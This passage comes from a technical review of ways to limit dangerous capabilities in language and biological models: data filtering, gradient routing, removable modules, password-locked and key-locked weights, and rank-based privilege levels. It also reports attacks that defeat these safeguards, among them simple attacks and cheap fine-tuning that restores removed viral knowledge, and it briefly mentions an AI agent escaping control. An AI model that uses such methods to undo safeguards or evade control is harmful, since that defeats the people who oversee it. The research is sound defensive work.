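towards −1, where each *g* is the direction of one push. An attacker who trains the model on harmful answers should then damage everything else it does.

Both methods are designed to stop attackers who train the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried simple attacks that involved no fine-tuning. A version of Llama protected by SEAM complied with 2% of one set of harmful requests before the attacks and 73% after. With TAR, the rate rose from 5% to 28%, much better than the unprotected model's 86% but still a large failure. These rates are higher than for a single try because they count a success if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked, but ten well-chosen variants achieved 85% of the full rate on average.

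Kuo and colleagues' explanation is that the harmful knowledge was in the model from the beginning. An attacker often doesn't need to teach the model anything and only has to get round its refusals. The researchers added a further layer of training against their own attacks, which lowered the success rates by 10% to 20%.

Defences have also failed against the fine-tuning they were built to resist. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model protected by one such defence, RepNoise, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the unprotected model. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and found that defences added after the main training were largely unsuccessful. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which classified fifteen defences and tested six, explains that early results can look so good because researchers decide how long the simulated attack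 lasts, whereas real attackers can keep training for as long as they can pay for it.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has held up better, because the model then has no hidden knowledge to uncover. The language models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) withstood more fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried, with recovery taking up to 10,000 steps. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data.

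### Viruses missing from biological models

Filtering training data has become the usual safeguard for specialised biological models, whose developers typically publish the weights. Evo 2 predicts and generates DNA sequences, much as a language model does with text. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The makers of ESM3-open, a model of proteins, also removed viral material. According to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), these omissions made ESM3 noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses and left Evo 2 poor at predictions about viruses that infect humans.

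Users can train a model on the data its developers left out. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that users had already done this with the first Evo model. It is harder to determine how much dangerous ability this restores.

Black and colleagues fine-tuned a mid-sized version of Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans and kept 12 others for testing. As a control, they trained another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. Perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16 on the viruses used for fine-tuning. On the 12 unseen viruses it fell only from 3.83 to 3.55, which was not significantly different from the control model's 3.73. The model had learned the viruses it was trained on, but there was only weak evidence that it had learned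 about viruses in general.

They also tested whether the models could predict which mutations would help the virus behind Covid-19 escape antibodies, although none of the models had been trained on that virus. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the adapted model scored 0.59, while the original and the control did no better than chance. EVEscape, a program built for this task, scored about 0.8. The adapted model had gained some relevant ability, but an attacker interested in this one task would have done better with EVEscape.

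This study tested Evo 2's predictions but not its ability to generate sequences, and the researchers had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could read at once. They may therefore have underestimated what it could do. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) proposes a wider set of tests, covering viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence. It also looks inside the network for knowledge that does not show up in the model's answers.

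Earlier work had shown that filtering ESM3-open's training data substantially weakened its predictions about mutations in viral proteins and did little harm elsewhere. Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed if its training data had included those viruses, so Black and colleagues could not tell what share of the lost ability their fine-tuning restored. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, some of them from the UK AI Security Institute, measured both the loss and the recovery by training protein models from scratch, with and without viral proteins. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion weights.

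Filtering worked, and it worked better on larger models. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two rankings match perfectly. In the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 and left the results for other proteins almost unchanged. Much of the loss came from retroviruses, the family the unfiltered models had learned best, and there was hardly any loss for influenza's family. Filtering may therefore make little difference for a virus that the model would not have learned much about anyway.

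Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one specialised chip and cost $47 to $79. Recovering the ability to predict viral sequences took at least three times as much computation for a model with 3 billion weights as for one with 650 million. Maiwald and colleagues think the computation needed might become a real obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has tested this.

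The team trained each model only once and used a single design, and the tests measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. The $79 price also leaves out finding and preparing the data, although most of the relevant protein data is public. Still, the price is so low that these uncertainties hardly affect the conclusion that an attacker with the data and some skill could undo the filter in models of this size.

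A model trained without data on one family of viruses learned little about that family from the others. If the data for a dangerous family were not public, an attacker would have trouble restoring the model's missing ability, even with a copy of the weights. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the data or to the models. Data controls could work for newly discovered or newly measured properties of viruses, but they come too late for sequences that thousands of people have already downloaded.

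### Whether the danger is in the model

All these tests examine a model, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that safety depends largely on the setting in which people use the model. For example, someone who asks for a persuasive email may want to sell shoes or steal passwords. The text can be identical, and the harm comes from the link that the sender adds. Examining the model could not distinguish the two uses, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defences elsewhere, such as in email filters.

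Their argument is convincing for phishing, where the ability to write a good email is common and harmless. It also applies to the virology case, where the vaccine researcher and the attacker ask the same question. A test can show that a model can answer, but not who will ask or whether a laboratory will sell the attacker what he needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open-weight models as a major gap in the evidence, partly because their robustness is hard to evaluate.

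Developers still have to decide whether to publish a model's weights, usually before they know who will use them. For rare abilities, it matters a great deal whether the model gives attackers something they cannot already get. OpenAI tried to answer that question by comparing its model with other downloadable models, which took account of the setting as well as the model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves see adversarial testing as useful early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do, giving the people who run the other defences time to prepare.

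A test that draws a dangerous ability out of a model should count for more than one that fails to. It gives the developer a strong reason to keep the weights private, because she cannot recall them after release. If testers fail to draw out a dangerous ability, the case for release depends on how hard they tried, how much a real attacker could spend, and what protection remains outside the model.

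## Training a model so that a capability can be taken out

Researchers who want to make a capability removable compare their methods with a model that never saw the relevant data, because models trained on filtered data have resisted retraining better than models with defences added afterwards.

### Filtering the training data

The models in *Deep Ignorance* each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers wanted to remove texts related to biological weapons but had too many documents to check each one closely, so they first searched for terms on a blocklist. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to cause concern and went straight into the training data. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then identified which of the remaining documents to remove. In the strictest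 version, the researchers skipped this second step and removed every document the search had caught.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but on one test of weapons-related biology they scored no better than chance. They withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times what defences added after training could withstand. This fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, so the need for computing power would not stop a determined attacker. A lack of good data might, since the texts and tests that the researchers borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

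Filtering did not help when a question came with a passage that contained the answer, because the filtered models could read the passage and use it. An attacker might therefore get further by connecting a filtered model to a search tool. The researchers also suggested that a company that keeps its weights private could connect a filtered model to a virology database for trusted users only, which would make the database a simple capability gate.

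*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. Researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary data and the other on data without the documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the score on multiple-choice questions about these subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's lead over chance fell by a third. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. However, the unfiltered model knew so little about the dangerous subjects that the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of filtering on a much stronger model.

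It is hard to decide which documents are dangerous. Chen and colleagues found that their most accurate classifier on artificial test documents was a large model that followed written instructions. But when they added it as a second check on real documents, the filtered model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model trained without filtering. Stricter filtering also reduced performance on harmless subjects, mostly chemistry and biology.

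In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A finer filter would discard less harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents reduced unwanted capabilities just as much, with less damage to the wanted ones.

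Outsiders know little about how much companies filter their training data. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, said that the big companies could afford this kind of work but were "incredibly secretive" about their training. OpenAI, however, has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for its open-weight model.

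Filtering also produces a single model with a fixed set of capabilities. A developer who wants to give virology capabilities to the vaccine researcher but not to the student has to train two models, one with the virology papers and one without. If she adds cybersecurity as a second restricted subject, she needs four models to cover every combination, each with its own full training run.

### Gradient routing

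An approach that takes less compute is to train one model on everything but control where in the network it stores the dangerous knowledge. After each prediction, the training algorithm calculates a set of adjustments, called the gradient, which can normally change weights throughout the network.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) apply a mask to the gradient. The mask is a set of numbers, usually 1 to let an adjustment through and 0 to block it. The developer uses different masks for different texts to control which parts of the network each text can change.

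The researchers tested gradient routing on a small model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove its ability to write stories about trees and forests. They added extra neurons to the network, used masks during training to steer what the model learned from words in the forest stories towards those neurons, and then deleted them. When every forest story was labelled, filtering those stories out of the training data gave the best protection against retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the capability than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

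This result is surprising, because a story without a label could change the whole network. Cloud and colleagues call their explanation absorption. Training on labelled stories first makes the spare neurons useful for predicting forest stories. When the model then trains on an unlabelled forest story, these neurons already help to predict it, so the rest of the network has less error to learn from. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one place in a model, and related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same place.

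They also tested a model with 0.7 billion weights, routing 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to one region. Deleting the region badly damaged the model's predictions on all subjects, so they repaired it with a little ordinary training. They then retrained it on two examples of hazardous biology. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was still 0.182 higher on biology than before the deletion, but only 0.032 higher on ordinary text. Excluding the 20 routed words barely changed the biology result, so the deletion had affected more than the model's predictions of those words.

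Shilov and colleagues improved the method by changing how each kind of text affects training. Training on text labelled as dangerous changes only the removable weights. For some of the text labelled as safe, those weights are temporarily set to zero, so the model has to learn to work without them. All other text trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero permanently.

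They first tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish. In one run, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. The rest of the network learned about as much Spanish from these as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many. This proportion was smaller in larger models, though the largest in this comparison had only 64 million weights.

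They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. For comparison, they trained two models on filtered data, one without the biology articles and the other also without articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Gradient routing removed more biology knowledge than either filter. It also preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter, which had excluded those articles. The model trained with gradient routing needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general performance as an ordinary one.

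The routed model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to regain an ordinary model's ability in biology, the same number as the model trained with the stricter filter. A model treated with a leading unlearning method needed only 50. Shilov and colleagues also pointed out that a single training run gave the developer two models, one with the removable weights and one without.

### A core and several modules

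*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended this from one removable region to several, using a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

Each layer of a language model contains a large block of neurons. GRAM keeps this block as the core module and adds a smaller auxiliary module beside it for each restricted subject. The restricted subjects in the main experiment were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each auxiliary module was a tenth as wide as the core.

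All active modules in a layer receive the same input, and the layer adds up their outputs:

*h*<sub>out</sub> = *m*<sub>1</sub>*E*<sub>1</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>) + *m*<sub>2</sub>*E*<sub>2</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>) + … + *m*<sub>5</sub>*E*<sub>5</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>)

Here *h*<sub>in</sub> is the input, *E*<sub>1</sub> is the core, and *E*<sub>2</sub> to *E*<sub>5</sub> are the auxiliary modules. Each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. If *E*<sub>2</sub> is the virology module and a user has access only to virology, the layer returns *E*<sub>1</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>) + *E*<sub>2</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>).

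Each training batch contains one kind of text. On a core batch, such as ordinary web pages, the core is active and learns. Sometimes the training program also switches on one auxiliary module at random, and that module learns from the same text. This prepares the model to handle ordinary text whether or not a user has extra modules.

On an auxiliary batch, such as one of virology papers, the core and the virology module make predictions together while the other three modules stay off. The virology module always learns from the batch, but the core does so only some of the time.

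Three settings control this process:

- Auxiliary spread is the probability that the core also learns from an auxiliary batch. It was 0.5 in the main experiment.
- Core robustness is the probability that a random auxiliary module joins in on a core batch. It was 0.2.
- The auxiliary factor determines how often the model sees each restricted subject. It was 4 for Lisp and 3 for the others, where 1 would mean no extra repetition.

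Anyone who serves the finished model only has to set the switches. Each of the four auxiliary modules can be turned on or off independently, so there are 16 capability profiles, from the core alone to the core with all four subjects. A fifth module would double this to 32. GRAM needs only one training run for all the profiles, while filtering would require a separate run for each.

### The compute ratio

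Roland and colleagues had to compare how well a model predicts virology papers with how well it predicts web pages or code. Raw losses are misleading for this, because a small improvement may take very little training in one subject and a great deal in another. They therefore converted each loss into an amount of training, using an ordinary model of the same size that had learned from all the data:

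compute ratio = steps the ordinary model needed to reach the tested model's loss ÷ steps it needed to reach its own final loss

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 2.50 on virology. The tested model has a loss of 2.63, which the ordinary model reached after 6,000 steps, so its compute ratio for virology is 6,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.60. The tested model's loss is only about 5% higher, but the ordinary model took the last 40% of its training to improve by that amount.

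In practice, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the ordinary model's losses, which also allows a ratio above 1 when a model does better than the ordinary one. They wanted a ratio of at least 1 for the core and the subjects a user is allowed to access, and as close to 0 as possible for the rest.

A virology paper consists largely of common words and ordinary grammar, which any language model can predict, so a ratio of 0.60 does not mean that the model has 60% of the ordinary model's ability in virology. In sample sentences, switching off a module mainly increased errors on specialised terms, such as "latency" in virology and "fission" in nuclear physics. Even perfect removal would therefore leave the ratio well above 0, so the ratio of a filtered model is a more realistic target than 0.

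### How well the modules worked

Roland and colleagues first trained a model with 26 million weights on about two million children's stories, divided into 48 topics. They gave four topics their own modules: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The table gives the average compute ratios, and the last column shows the results after the researchers fine-tuned each model on 128 passages from each removed topic.

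| Method | Core | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Separate adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering in every column. Unlearning initially removed less, and fine-tuning restored nearly all of what unlearning had removed. Turning off the alien module also changed the stories the model wrote. When a prompt described a boy woken by a strange whirring sound, the model continued with a small glowing alien if the module was on, and had the boy find tiny robots working in the fields if it was off.

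Kept and removed topics remained separate when the researchers increased the number of modules to 20, although removal became slightly less complete. The researchers also varied how often the core learned from auxiliary batches. When it never did, the kept topics scored 0.88 and the removed ones 0.69. When it always did, the scores rose to 1.04 and 0.89. A core that learns something about a restricted subject can help with it, but that knowledge remains when the module is off.

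The main experiment trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each restricted subject. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering on the core, the subjects kept and the subjects removed. Producing the five profiles in the comparison took five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from a removed subject restored much less of the model's capability in that subject under GRAM than after unlearning.

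A simpler method did as well as GRAM in most of this experiment. The researchers trained a model on core data only, froze it, and then trained a small adapter for each restricted subject. Adapters have existed for years and are easier to add to a model than GRAM. But when the researchers switched on all four adapters at once, performance generally got worse, while GRAM's modules still worked together. This difference matters because most of the 16 profiles combine several subjects. The evidence is limited, because the researchers mainly tested one subject at a time or all four together.

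GRAM had a clearer advantage when the labels were incomplete. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data for a model with 400 million weights. Filtering and the adapter method treated all the unlabelled text as safe, so the core learned restricted subjects from it. GRAM switched on and trained every module on the unlabelled text. When all four auxiliary modules were then switched off, the compute ratio for the restricted subjects was 0.60 under GRAM and 0.85 under both other methods. GRAM's core score was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99.

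Absorption would explain this result, though the researchers have not tested that explanation directly. They also had to change the module sizes to make GRAM work well with missing labels. Still, the result is probably the most useful finding for developers, because nobody can label an internet-sized collection of text perfectly.

The researchers then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the amount of data in proportion. Both filtering and GRAM removed subjects more effectively from larger models. A small model mostly learns general language, which it can pick up from any text, while a larger one gains more from the specialised papers and so loses more when it never sees them.

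Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better. But every model was fine-tuned on the same half a million tokens, which is a smaller share of the training data for a large model than for a small one. The trend therefore partly reflects the design of the test. The two largest sizes had only one run each. The 5-billion-weight GRAM model also did better on virology than expected from the trend, apparently because the researchers changed a detail of how they combined training batches.

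### From experiments to products

Leading models have far more than five billion weights, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether the trends continue at that size. They also expect that building GRAM into a commercial model would take a lot of work and add complexity that companies may prefer to avoid.

None of these models went through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues say this training could strengthen or weaken the separation. A developer could easily weaken it by accident. If the chatbot's training examples include detailed answers about viruses, and the core is free to learn from them, some virology could end up in every profile. The developer would have to label and route those examples as well, then retest the modules.

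The experiments also measured prediction error, or loss, rather than what a person could do with the model. Loss usually predicts performance on practical tasks fairly well, but it does not show whether a novice would get further in building a weapon with the model's help. Shilov and colleagues had the same problem because their models were too small to get meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge.

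A user who persuades the model to ignore its instructions cannot switch on a module that is off, but a thief who steals the complete weights gets every module. For an open-weight release, the developer could delete the restricted modules first, which would leave users with something close to a filtered model. Those users could still retrain it with enough data or give it virology texts to read.

The method also suits some capabilities better than others. Knowledge of virology or Lisp is concentrated in papers and programs that a developer can label. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering may work for such precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as toxic language. Persuasion and long-term planning would probably be difficult to isolate too, because examples of both appear in novels, business plans, history books and many other kinds of text. Removable modules therefore offer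 limited protection against loss of control, since an agent trying to escape would rely on these skills.

### Entangled capabilities

Two capabilities are entangled when what a model learns for one also serves the other. Some entanglement comes from how the network happens to store what it learns. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments, for example, unrelated skills shared neurons. Gradient routing can reduce this kind of entanglement by training each subject into its own part of the network.

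Vaccines and biological weapons are entangled in a different way, because developing them can require the same knowledge. A vaccine developer needs to know which mutations could help a virus escape the immune system, so that her vaccine still works against new variants. An attacker could use this to make a virus more dangerous. Removing the knowledge from a model makes it unavailable to both of them, wherever in the network it was stored.

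Cloud and colleagues describe a tradeoff in filtering training data. A model trained without texts about weapons may still learn enough from general biology to help build one, but removing general biology too would make the model useless to biologists. They think gradient routing could allow a better compromise by removing a smaller set of abilities, but they accept that removing one capability may necessarily harm another. Roland and colleagues likewise write that cleanly separating capabilities may be impossible with any method.

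The filtering experiments offer some evidence that the subject matter itself is partly responsible. When Shilov and colleagues left only the biology articles out of the Wikipedia training data, the model also became worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science, although it was trained on all the articles on those subjects. The missing articles contained some biology that would have helped the model with medicine. Deleting shared neurons cannot have caused the damage, because the researchers deleted none.

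Developers may be able to divide some subjects more finely. For example, a module for vaccine manufacturing could leave out much of what is known about how viruses spread, and some users would need only that module. But a researcher studying how a virus changes over time needs the same knowledge that makes an attacker dangerous. Once the virology module is on for her, the protection depends on keeping attackers out of her account.

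## Several capability tiers in one set of weights

A company that serves both the vaccine researcher and the student may want to give them different capabilities without training a separate model for each. Roland and colleagues' removable modules are one way to do this. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) describes the more usual approach, in which companies vary access outside the weights by giving each group of users its own filter settings or maintaining another model for them.

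A filter leaves the restricted capability in the model, so a user may get a forbidden answer by trying often enough. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, give the odds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If one attempt in a thousand works, a user who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This overstates the danger for a company that monitors its users, because it can close the account long before the thousandth attempt. Finding a prompt with even a small chance of working is also hard. But if the model cannot do the task at all, the chance of success is zero however many times the user tries.

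### Removing a capability or withholding its answers

A model that fails every virology question may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but not use it. Rauba and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart in a model with about a billion weights. They used a probe, a small program trained to predict the right answer from the numbers inside the network.

The model had to judge whether the brackets in a sequence were correctly paired. When the researchers told it to refuse and write a poem about the moon instead, its answers were no better than chance. The probe could still find the right answer inside the network almost as often as the model normally gave it, so the instruction had not removed the ability. When the researchers restricted the network's internal calculations severely enough, the probe failed too.

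A successful probe shows that the information is there, but a failed one is weaker evidence that it is missing. These probes could only detect information stored in a fairly simple form, so a better one might have found more.

How thoroughly a developer has to remove a capability also depends on what access the attacker has. If he can only send requests to the developer's server, the developer can run a restricted version of the model for him and keep the full one for others. If he has the weights, he can run the model however he likes.

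### Passwords in the prompt

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) gave one model two levels of ability by training it to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. They wanted models with known hidden abilities so that they could check whether testers would find those abilities, and were not trying to control access.

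For coding, they fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on two kinds of examples. Prompts with the password were paired with good code, and prompts without it were paired with the poor code of a much weaker model. The trained model then coded like the weaker model unless the user supplied the password.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that such a model "possesses" the skill but does not "exhibit" it. A model possesses a skill if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt does not count if it supplies the skill itself, for example by including a French–English dictionary in a test of translating French words.

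Fine-tuning easily undid the locks. On tasks that needed long answers, one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on one skill could also unlock others, even when they had different passwords. A password in the prompt would therefore give a published model very little protection.

### A secret key for the weights

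El Feghali and colleagues designed their tiered language models to keep a capability locked after publication, with the lock in the weights instead of the prompt. Everyone downloads the same file, which runs as an ordinary public model. Authorised users also receive a secret key, which lists parts of the network to swap with one another. After the swaps, the same numbers form a different model, much as the letters of "listen" also spell "silent".

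The key swaps neurons between layers. It also swaps a few attention heads, the units that let a model relate one word to others in the text. For a model with 650 million weights, the key specified 2,742 neuron swaps and five attention-head swaps, which together moved about 5% of the weights.

Adding a key to a finished model makes it perform worse. When the researchers randomly swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen3-8B, an existing open-weight model, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. A tiered model therefore has to learn to work in both arrangements from the start, and its training has two stages.

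In the first stage, the model trains on public text both with and without the key. The movable 5% of the weights are updated using only the errors made with the key, while the other 95% are updated using errors made with and without it. Training therefore never adjusts the movable weights to suit the public, keyless arrangement, which comes to depend mainly on the other weights.

In the second stage, the developer freezes the 95% and trains the movable weights on private data, with the key applied. The public model still contains those weights, so changing them could damage it or teach it some of the private material. To limit this, the developer adds a penalty:

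training target = errors on private data with the key + *β* × change in public predictions without the key

The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers used 0.1. A higher value protects the public model better, but the keyed model learns less from the private data.

The first of three kinds of private skill tested was Spanish, which the 650-million-weight model learned from four billion tokens of text. Its predictions of Spanish improved steadily with the key but did not improve without it. Its English did not get worse in either case.

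Next, the researchers trained the same model to follow instructions and had another language model judge its answers on a standard test. The keyed version's win rate rose from about 50% to more than 85% within 500 training steps. The public version's win rate fell to about 15%, roughly what they expected from a model without this training.

The last test used a smaller model, with 180 million weights, and short biographies of 400 invented people. Each biography gave an age, a profession, a hobby and an exact salary. The model learned to complete all of them perfectly with the key, but never produced a correct answer without it.

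Training required modestly more computation. Running both arrangements at every step would roughly double it, but the keyed arrangement worked nearly as well when trained only once every 20 steps, which added about 5%. The public model also needed about 6% more steps to match an ordinary model.

### How well the key protects a published model

El Feghali and colleagues also used the biographies to test what an attacker could recover from the weights without the key. They simulated an attacker who had half of the biographies by fine-tuning the public model on that half. The model learned those biographies easily, but the fine-tuning recovered nothing about the other people, even after 100 passes through the data. An attacker would have done just as well with a model that had never seen any of the biographies.

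This result is much better than the one for password-locked models, but the comparison is not quite fair because Greenblatt and colleagues mostly locked general skills such as coding, where one example can bring back the whole skill. Knowing one invented person's salary does not help predict another's. As in Deeb and Roger's unlearning tests, failing to recover the other facts does not prove that they cannot be recovered.

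Average accuracy also stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the key's correct swaps. The released weights contained statistical traces that partly revealed which units the key moved, but not how to pair them. The researchers accept that a stronger attack might use those traces to narrow the search. They tried only three kinds of attack and offer no mathematical proof of security.

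Even a perfect lock would protect only information that the attacker cannot get elsewhere. When the simulated attacker trained the public model on biographies he already had, it learned them about as quickly as an ordinary model would have. Someone with a large collection of virology papers could presumably teach it virology in the same way. The method is therefore better suited to a company's private records than to published knowledge.

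A leaked key would be a serious problem. The key for the 650-million-weight model could fit in about 13 kilobytes, so it would be easy to pass on. The developer could train a new model with a different key, but the old key would still unlock every copy of the old model.

A developer could avoid some of these risks by putting the private skill in an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and giving it only to authorised users, so that the public model has nothing to unlock. An adapter 1% of the model's size learned Spanish about as well as the keyed model did. El Feghali and colleagues prefer keys because they are hundreds or thousands of times smaller and running many adapters on one server is inefficient. They also object that withholding adapters prevents outside researchers from studying the whole model. These are real advantages of keys, but a developer worried mainly about misuse might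 reasonably choose the adapter.

A key could also be useful for a model that the company keeps on its own servers. If the company stored the key separately, a thief who copied only the weights would get the public version. This is an advantage over removable modules.

The researchers extended the method to three private tiers by giving a small model three keys, each moving a different 5% of the weights. They trained the tiers in order on German, Turkish and Spanish, adding a penalty for damage to the languages already learned. A user in the second tier applies the first two keys and gets German and Turkish. Each tier learned its language without losing the earlier ones, and the public model barely changed.

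This arrangement suits an organisation with ranked levels of clearance. It works less well when people need different subjects, because anyone who needs only Spanish must also be given German and Turkish. If the subjects were virology and cybersecurity, one group of specialists would get a dangerous capability it did not need.

### Reducing what the model can compute

Under the security principle of least privilege, a user gets only the access a task requires. Rauba and colleagues apply this principle to the calculations a model can perform while it answers. They assume that the attacker can only send requests and that the company controls how the model runs.

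The design has three parts. A monitor collects information about a request, such as the prompt and the user's role. An allocator uses this information to choose a privilege level. An enforcer restricts the model's calculations to that level before the model answers. The weights do not change, so the next user can get a different level.

The enforcer works on weight matrices, the tables of numbers that a network uses to turn one list of numbers into another. The researchers write each matrix as a sum of simple components, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row:

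*W*(*g*) = *b*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*<sub>*g*</sub>*a*<sub>*g*</sub>

Here *g* is the privilege level, each *b* is a column and each *a* is a row. At level 3, the model uses only the first three components. The number of components limits the matrix's rank, or how many independent directions its output can vary in.

Suppose a small matrix has two components, and level 1 uses only the first. This component turns the input (1, 1) into (6, 3), and the first number of its output is always twice the second. No user input can therefore make the layer produce (6, 4) at level 1. Level 2 adds the second component, which contributes (0, 1) for the input (1, 1) and so makes (6, 4) possible. The layer can still do everything at level 2 that it could at level 1, because the developer can set the second component's contribution to zero.

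Simply cutting components out of a finished model ruins it, so Rauba and colleagues trained the model further, using the full version and a randomly chosen reduced version at every step. Afterwards, its general ability to predict text stayed fairly stable across most levels and got noticeably worse only at the lowest.

On simple puzzles, reducing the level hurt performance on hard problems much more than on easy ones. The researchers therefore built an allocator that starts at the lowest level and moves up when the model is uncertain. On the bracket task, the allocator got 90% of answers right with an average of 240 components per matrix, while the full model got 99% right with 2,048.

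That policy saves capacity, but it would be a poor way to restrict virology. A difficult question from an attacker could make the model uncertain, and the allocator would respond by giving the model more capability. A company would need to set a maximum level based on who the user is. The design allows this, but the experiments did not test it, since the allocators saw only the prompt.

Lowering the level throughout the network also weakens the model somewhat in every subject. To target particular subjects, Rauba and colleagues changed the level separately in different parts of a model with half a billion weights. Most single changes had little effect, but a few lowered scores in some subjects more than others. They then searched for combinations and found some that lowered scores in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, while largely preserving those in other subjects.

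They do not claim that any component contains chemistry knowledge, and they warn that a user might still recover the suppressed ability by adapting their prompts. Someone with the weights could also recover it by fine-tuning the model or turning every component back on.

### Combining restrictions

Vanagas, who also worked on the earlier paper, built on this method with colleagues to study what happens when several restrictions apply at once. They describe the model as having a set of dials, each with a fixed number of levels, and call one complete setting of the dials a configuration. Their main model had 84 dials with ten levels each, giving 10<sup>84</sup> possible configurations.

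A simplified model might have one dial for virology and another for cybersecurity, each with levels from 0 to 3. A vaccine researcher would get level 3 in virology and level 1 in cybersecurity, and a security engineer would get the reverse.

| Who is using the model | Virology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 3 | 1 |
| Engineer | 1 | 3 |
| One person subject to both sets of limits | 1 | 1 |
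| Researcher and engineer sharing answers | 3 | 3 |

The third row is the *meet* of the first two configurations, which takes the lower level on each dial. It would apply to a consultant who works for both employers and must obey both policies. The last row is the *join*, which takes the higher level on each dial. If the researcher and the engineer share their answers, each can benefit from the other's access.

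In practice, each dial controls a weight matrix that may matter for many subjects, so the researchers have to search for a combination of settings that weakens the model in one subject, such as biology, but not in others.

Vanagas and colleagues prove that adding a second restriction cannot bring back what the first one removed, assuming that turning a dial down never makes the model better at the restricted subject. The combined configuration, called the meet, is at or below both original configurations on every dial, so under this assumption it cannot be more accurate on that subject than either of them.

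The assumption was false for individual dials. Turning one dial down raised accuracy in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 percentage points. But the proof only needs the assumption to hold between a meet and the configurations that form it. On new questions, combining configurations into a meet restored at most 2.4 points of the suppressed accuracy, and none of these increases was statistically significant. More often, adding a restriction reduced accuracy further. Combined configurations therefore stayed approximately secure in these tests, though the proof does not guarantee this.

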